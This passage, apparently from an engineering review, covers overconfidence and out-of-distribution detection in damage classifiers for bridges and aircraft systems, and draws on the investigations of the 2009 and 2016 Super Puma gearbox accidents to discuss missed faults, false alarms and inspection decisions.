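They also give an upper limit on confidence within any chosen distance of a point. Starting from images of random noise, they used this limit to find regions where their own model's confidence could not exceed 1.1/M, then searched those regions for the inputs that made rival methods most confident. Every rival failed on at least one dataset. These methods had looked sound on ordinary noise, so passing a few trials with random inputs is poor evidence that a safeguard works.

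For inputs with fixed limits, Meinke and Hein also describe a simpler background, which makes every permitted value equally likely. An engineer could use this background for a sensor. Suppose the feature in the running example can take any value from −50 to 50, so the background density is 0.01, and the engineer thinks 1% of measurements come from unlisted conditions. The probability of an unlisted condition is then 0.2% at x = 5, 69% at x = 8 and 91% at x = 10.

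The result depends on both the assumed range and λ. With a range ten times as wide, the 91% falls to about 50%. With λ = 1, the value Meinke and Hein used in their experiments, the probability at x = 5 rises from 0.2% to 16%, although x = 5 is fairly ordinary for the damaged state. They say that λ should in principle reflect the cost of overconfident predictions. If a decision analysis already includes those costs, it would be cleaner for λ to represent only how common unlisted conditions are.

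Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a "none of these" class to a neural network. Earlier versions of this idea gave the extra class the same kind of score as the others, so far from the data any class could win. Rashid and colleagues give it a score built from squares:

z(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(x)² + b, with every wᵢ > 0,

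where the gᵢ(x) are the numbers that the network passes to its last layer. The ordinary scores grow in proportion to these numbers and the new one grows with their squares. Confidence in a listed class therefore can't approach 1 far away, and for a ReLU network the extra class wins along almost every direction.

In the running example, the scores could be 0 for "undamaged", 3x − 4.5 for "damaged" and 0.5x² − 12 for "none of these". At x = 3 the scores are 0, 4.5 and −7.5, so the classifier still reports damage. At x = 10 they are 0, 25.5 and 38, and "none of these" gets a probability of over 99.999%. For Gaussian states with a spread of 1, a flat background density would contribute exactly the term 0.5x² to the log-odds, so here the added class and the background distribution are equivalent safeguards.

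The theorem concerns the limit. The constants determine where the extra class takes over, which in this example is below −4.9 and above 7.9. Rashid and colleagues learn the constants from an auxiliary set of outlying inputs. An engineer without such a set would have to invent one, and the classifier would then be less confident about the faults the engineer had thought of.

### What an "unknown" state is worth

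For an inspection rule, the new state also needs costs, and it is easy to enter them in a way that defeats the purpose.

Suppose the damaged state in the running example means critical damage, with the costs from the simulated structure. Suppose also that one in five unlisted conditions is as dangerous as critical damage and the rest, such as frost or a loose sensor, are harmless. The engineer might enter "unknown" as a single state with the average utilities of these conditions, −7.4 for doing nothing and −20.2 for a repair. Doing nothing is then the best action for both "unknown" and "undamaged". These two states share almost all the probability at x = 10, so the EVPI there is about 0.01 and the engineer does not inspect.

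The owner pays an inspector to find a specific condition, such as a broken weld or a loose cable, so it is a mistake to treat "unknown" as a possible finding. The engineer should instead split the "unknown" state into an unlisted condition that needs a repair and one that doesn't. The probability of needing a repair at x = 10 is then 0.91 × 0.2, or about 18%. The EVPI is 9.9, which exceeds the inspection price of 7, so the engineer has the bridge inspected.

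With the split, an inspection is worthwhile at x = 10 if the dangerous share of unlisted conditions is between 14% and 84%, so an owner needs only a rough estimate of the share. If 5% are dangerous, the EVPI is 2.5 and the rule is to accept the risk. Meinke and Hein's equal probabilities amount to a share of 50% when there are two states, and 25% when there are four and only one needs a repair. If an engineer sets the share explicitly, it no longer depends on how many states are listed, and the engineer can defend it or change it.

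### Ensembles

An ensemble of different kinds of classifiers can also reduce confidence at x = 10. Averaging the Student-t classifier and the shared-covariance Gaussian classifier gives a probability of damage of about 50% there, because the two assign nearly all their probability to opposite labels. The EVPI is then about 14.7, so the owner inspects. At x = −10, however, both assign nearly all their probability to the bridge being undamaged, so the average is just as confident as its members.

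The two models disagree at x = 10 only because their tails differ. Several shared-covariance Gaussian classifiers, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels, would almost always agree on "damaged" at that point. ReLU networks can similarly agree far from their training data.

### Do the detectors ask the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise detectors that rely on a trained classifier. Some measure how unsure the classifier is about an input's class, but a classifier can be unsure about a familiar input that is ambiguous and confident about an unfamiliar one. Others measure how far an input is from the training data, using the features the classifier has learned. The classifier learns only features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

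Researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distance rejection could pick out dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For networks trained on ImageNet, they also trained a separate detector on examples of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even with this unfair advantage, the detector could not clearly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar pictures using the networks' features alone. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised distance rejection's score by more than ten points on average, but the combinations that helped with one kind of unfamiliar picture made detection worse for others. The researchers conclude that larger models, ensembles and an added class for unseen inputs don't fix the mismatch.

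Part of this criticism does not apply to the Gaussian mixture classifier, because engineers choose its four frequencies before training and p(x) directly measures how improbable those frequencies are. But a detector that uses only these frequencies cannot detect local damage that leaves all four unchanged, just as a network trained to tell cats from trucks could barely detect that dogs were unfamiliar.

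A different objection is that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not find wrong labels, because a model can label an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work by Guérin and colleagues, which found that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. In the running example, severe damage at x = 7 would set off the 1% alarm even though the classifier correctly favours "damaged".

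This objection is weaker than it looks for a bridge, because an alarm leads to an inspection, which produces a label. Confirming that x = 7 means damage is useful even if the classifier had already predicted it, since the next such measurement will be familiar. The objection would be stronger for an aircraft on its final approach, when there is no time for an inspection.

### An experiment with three monitors

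In the 2026 work on such an aircraft, Dario and colleagues trained a neural network to find the runway in synthetic pictures taken during landing, and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 runways that were not in its training data. It made an error on 20.2% of the pictures. They then added three monitors, each of which could reject a picture. One used other instruments to check that the aircraft was within its intended range of positions and angles. Another compared four properties of the picture, such as brightness, with their distributions in the training data, and rejected extreme values. The third looked for unusual values inside the network.

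They score a monitor by its safety gain (the share of all pictures where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects), its residual hazard (wrong but accepted) and its availability cost (right but rejected). These figures also give the share of rejected pictures that were really errors:

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Errors among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 20.5% | 22% |
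| Picture properties | 19.1% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 24% |

Rejecting pictures at random would give 20%, so on these pictures the monitor of picture properties, which most resembles a density threshold, was barely better than chance at finding errors. Its safety gain was 4.1%, compared with the 3.9% that random rejection at the same rate would achieve.

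The same monitor looked much better on pictures that the researchers had deliberately degraded. With moderate blur, it caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture, including the 58% that the network got right. With moderate "frosted" blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected about as many pictures as when they were clean and missed most of the errors. The monitor inside the network did worst on heavy noise, where it caught fewer than 6% of the errors.

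Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors complement one another, since together they filtered out almost half the errors, but they judge the loss of availability still too great for safety-critical use. A bridge owner should expect the same tradeoff between filtering out errors and keeping the system available. A report that an alarm catches all the damage means little unless it also gives the number of inspections the alarm triggers. The fair comparison is with the damage found by the same number of inspections on randomly chosen days.

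### Detectors in a safety case

In regulated industries, evidence of this kind can go into a safety case, which is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review how detectors can support such an argument from design through to operation. They distinguish three kinds of unfamiliar input, using the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's intended use. A rare European sign is within its intended use, but the designers collected too little data on it. The third kind is a common sign that the model failed to learn despite adequate data.

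The distinction affects what a bridge owner should do after a density alarm. A first hard frost is within the classifier's intended use, so the owner should label the new data and retrain. A flood that scours the foundations may be outside anything the classifier was designed for, in which case the owner should stop relying on it. For an alarm to be useful, the owner needs a response plan, which Hodge and colleagues write should set out the immediate action, how to assess the impact and how to correct the cause.

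Unfamiliar data can also have causes unrelated to the structure, such as a loose sensor mounting or software that expects Celsius and receives Fahrenheit. Engineers can check for many of these directly. On the Z24 bridge, a rule that flagged any deck temperature below the coldest in the training data would have detected the first hard frost, regardless of the measured frequencies. Such a rule needs no labels or density model. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rules like this, which is much harder to do for a threshold on p(x). The rule would not detect a new kind of damage in mild weather, so the owner would still need another safeguard.

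## Field records of missed faults and false alarms

Offshore helicopters provide unusually good field evidence about monitoring because their operators have measured gearbox vibration for decades and official investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents. Investigators attributed two gearbox failures, in 2009 and 2016, to undetected fatigue cracks. They did not attribute either accident to a classifier's confidence in an unfamiliar input, but their accounts show how engineers come to miss a fault and how a false alarm can cause harm beyond the cost of a needless inspection.

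### The 2009 accident

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter was flying from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke apart and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died. The official UK investigation, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), traced the failure to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of eight small gears that circle a central one. The crack probably began on the surface where the gear's bearing runs.

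Accelerometers on the helicopter measured vibration, and software reduced the signals to condition indicators, numbers that summarise the vibration of each component. An indicator could raise an alert only by crossing a threshold. About 19% had one, and none of those were for bearings. The helicopter also had magnetic chip detectors, which catch metal particles in the oil and send a warning when they bridge a gap of about 2.3 mm for 15 seconds.

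| Date in 2009 | Chip warnings from the planet-gear module | What engineers saw on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 667 | no alert |
| 25 March, first flights | 76 | alert |
| 25 March, second flights | 94 | alert |
| 26–31 March | 0 | no alert |
| 1 April, before the loss of oil pressure | 4 | nothing, as the helicopter never returned |

The data card had not closed down properly, probably because it was full, so the ground software showed no alerts for the 667 warnings in the data. Investigators never explained why there were so many warnings.

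Engineers took the helicopter out of service on 25 March. At first they found nothing on the detector, then they found a single particle 2.9 mm long. It had come from the gear that later failed, but they judged it to be silver or cadmium plating, which the maintenance instructions called "unimportant", and cancelled a plan to replace the gearbox. The instructions described each kind of particle in words, without pictures. The engineers kept checking the detectors and found no more particles, but the gearbox failed about 36 flying hours after they had found the first.

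A false alarm contributed to the mistake. The engineers had also noticed an abnormal vibration trend on a different gear, so they telephoned the manufacturer. The trend later turned out to be caused by an error in the ground software. During the calls, the manufacturer's specialist came to believe the particles were from another part of the gearbox. He advised that the helicopter could fly the next morning if further checks found nothing abnormal, and the engineers took his email as a complete list of what to do.

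Jarvis and Sleight think the engineers would probably have followed the maintenance manual if they had found the particle on its own. The manual required them to remove the planet-gear module and check a ring of magnets, where more particles might have collected. In the earlier decision analysis, a false alarm leads to a needless inspection or repair. Here it distracted people from a real fault, a loss the analysis leaves out.

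### Ordinary measurements from a failing gear

The investigators also had GE Aviation reanalyse the vibration data with a density model, which compares several indicators at once with data from the rest of the fleet. The reanalysis showed no anomaly related to the failure. The indicators for the second-stage planet gears and bearings, including the gear that broke, were well within the normal range.

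The test was imperfect because the monitoring software had used the wrong rotation speeds for some of the bearing indicators, which invalidated them. It still suggests that an alarm based on input density would not have gone off, because the measurements were ordinary even though the gear was in a very unusual condition. A relevance vector machine would probably not have helped either, since its predictions become uncertain only for inputs away from its training data.

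The damage was hard to detect from vibration mainly because bearings vibrate weakly and at high frequencies, so the signal fades before it reaches a distant sensor, and because planet bearings move around inside the gearbox as they turn. Reviewers looked at every case of similar bearing damage on this helicopter type between the accident and August 2010 and found no change in vibration in any of them. Metal debris had revealed the damage each time.

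Timing also made detection harder, because the system collected data from the planet bearings only every 45 minutes, and only in steady cruise. The last reading came 35 minutes before the cockpit microphone picked up the first sign of damage, a sound the pilots could not hear. The chip detector sent another warning about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but the detector was not connected to a cockpit display.

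The monitoring failed partly because the sensors couldn't detect this kind of damage and partly because people misread the one useful piece of evidence, and a better-calibrated classifier would not have solved either problem.

### The 2016 accident

Seven years later, a helicopter of a related model lost its main rotor near Bergen, and all 13 people on board died. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) found a fatigue fracture in the same kind of planet gear. The crack started at a tiny surface pit, spread below the surface and released little debris. The chip detectors gave no warning, so this time engineers had no particle to misread. The board noted that European certification rules did not specify how well such detectors had to perform.

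The investigators describe a failure mode that nobody had anticipated or assessed. A classifier would have had no class for it, which can make class probabilities misleading. But for a classifier to be overconfident on an outlying input, the measurements must also be outlying, and the investigators concluded that the monitoring systems were unlikely to detect this failure at all. The case therefore supports improving the sensors more than changing the classifier.

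Both investigations also found that the manufacturer had missed chances to learn from damaged gears. Engineers rejected most second-stage planet gears before the end of their intended life, but the manufacturer did not routinely examine the rejected gears. Jarvis and Sleight heard that overhaul workshops threw some away. One gear sent to the laboratory in 2005 had a crack that the examination failed to identify. Jarvis and Sleight suggest that identifying it might have led to preventive measures before the 2009 accident.

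Every rejected gear could have provided a scarce kind of label for training a classifier. Risk-based active learning assumes that paying for an inspection produces a correct label. In this fleet, people removed the part and paid for the work, but often nobody recorded the fault in a form that the monitoring engineers could use.

### Thresholds and a density alarm in service

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes a luckier case from 2002. Engineers removed a Super Puma gearbox after a chip warning and found a large crack in one of its gears. Such a crack would normally shed no debris, but a secondary crack had happened to release a fragment. Unlike the 2009 failure, this one had also affected the vibration measurements. Some indicators had been drifting, but the monitoring system had raised no alert.

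In response, the authority commissioned GE Aviation to develop the density model that investigators later applied to the 2009 data. Like the classifiers in structural monitoring, it uses a mixture of Gaussians, but it calculates how well new data fit a model of normal behaviour and has no health states or class probabilities. The developers chose this approach because labelled faults were too rare for supervised learning and the same fault can produce different symptoms in different gearboxes.

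The developers' supposedly normal data contained many oddities. Two gearboxes dominated the fleet's readings for one indicator, apparently because of instrument faults. Each gearbox had its own normal range, and maintenance often made an indicator jump. An outlying input could therefore easily come from a faulty sensor or a recent repair. The developers removed groups of data that looked unrepresentative and built a second set of models that compared each new reading with the median of that gearbox's history. A bridge owner could use the same comparison to keep harmless differences between bridges from triggering alarms.

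Bristow Helicopters tried the system on its fleet, initially 15 helicopters, in 2006 and 2008. According to the final report, the system detected faults better than the existing thresholds and reduced the rate of false alerts. GE Aviation developed the system and prepared the report, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the authority judged the system effective and practical, and helicopter manufacturers began to adopt it or develop their own versions.

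The scale of this monitoring explains why operators worry so much about false alerts. The system analysed 35 components per helicopter. Suppose each analysis had a false-alarm rate of 1% per day and the errors were independent. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given helicopter would be

1 − 0.99³⁵ = 30%,

or four to five of the 15 helicopters every day. A rate of 0.1% would reduce the chance to 3.4% per helicopter, or one false alarm in the fleet about every two days. These rates are invented, but they show why an engineer might set a threshold high enough to miss some real faults.

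### What false alarms cost

A manufacturer may also respond to false alarms by giving up a monitoring method. Until the mid-1980s, operators regularly sent samples of gearbox oil for analysis, which can reveal microscopic metal particles before any are large enough for a chip detector. In 1986, the manufacturer of the Super Puma told operators that it would no longer support oil analysis. In its letter, which Jarvis and Sleight reproduce, the manufacturer acknowledged that the method could detect some failures early but complained of extra maintenance, transport costs, lost operating time and "unjustified removal operations". It also claimed that waiting for the conventional warnings had never jeopardised safety.

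A similar gearbox failure in Brunei, which killed 12 people in 1980, had already provided some evidence for oil analysis. Staff there had found large amounts of debris for six weeks but allowed too much of it because they misunderstood an unfamiliar metric term. The operator had also been collecting oil samples but received no useful results in time. Investigators later reanalysed the results and found that the method could have given a timely warning. After the 2009 accident, Jarvis and Sleight recommended that the manufacturer introduce further monitoring, such as analysis of debris in the oil, though nobody can know whether this would have caught the crack.

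A false alarm also costs some parties more than others. The manufacturer owned the gearboxes in this fleet and leased them for a fixed charge per flying hour, so an operator could replace one early without spending more. The operator might then lose only some time through a needless removal, while the manufacturer paid for the overhaul. A decision analysis that assumes a single owner and a single repair price would leave out this conflict of interest.

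### How far monitoring guides maintenance

Helicopter operators act on monitoring data every day, but owners of bridges and buildings mostly don't. Kamariotis and colleagues write that monitoring typically begins late in a structure's life, when engineers already suspect a problem or want to extend its service. Because these engineers are already paying attention to the structure, they are less likely to rely only on a classifier's confident "undamaged" when deciding whether to inspect it.

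Kamariotis and colleagues also note that operators usually act on the data by setting a threshold in advance, using engineering judgement. Operators rarely optimise the decision formally, as the EVPI rule does. Owners have more freedom to use monitoring for serviceability, such as keeping a bridge comfortable to cross, than for safety, where regulations are stricter. Owners therefore currently have the least freedom to rely on a classifier where its errors would be most dangerous.

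*Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies of vibration-based monitoring that try to transfer models between structures, environments or simulations. It reports that models trained in one set of conditions often perform poorly in another, and that researchers often neglect to quantify uncertainty. If owners began to rely on such models without correcting these problems, confident errors on unfamiliar inputs would become a more practical concern.

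### Why a confident error leaves little trace

These records can't confirm or rule out the kind of overconfidence that Hughes and colleagues describe, because a threshold system produces no class probabilities and its failures don't show how a classifier would have behaved. Failures are also rare. The manufacturer recorded only nine cases of planet-gear surface damage on the 2009 helicopter's type between 2001 and 2009, though that count was incomplete.

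Records from systems that did use classifiers would be biased too, because a needless repair is easier to notice than a missed one. A confident but wrong "undamaged" classification is discovered only if the structure fails or a later inspection finds the damage, and by then the measurement may be years old. A simple count of known errors would therefore tend to overstate the number of false alarms relative to missed faults.

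To study the problem in service, an owner would need to store the features, class probabilities and input density for every measurement, along with the findings of each inspection. Some inspections would have to be chosen at random, because otherwise the classifier's confidence would determine which of its errors were discovered.

Getting enough inspections is the hardest part. Suppose a classifier gives "undamaged" a probability of 99.7%, and engineers inspect 100 structures with that label and find no damage. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, ten times the rate the classifier implies. Lowering that upper limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 inspections with no damage found. If 100 bridges were each inspected every two years, this would take 20 years, even if every bridge had the 99.7% label at each inspection. Only a fraction of those cases would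 be outlying inputs, so estimating their error rate separately would take even longer.
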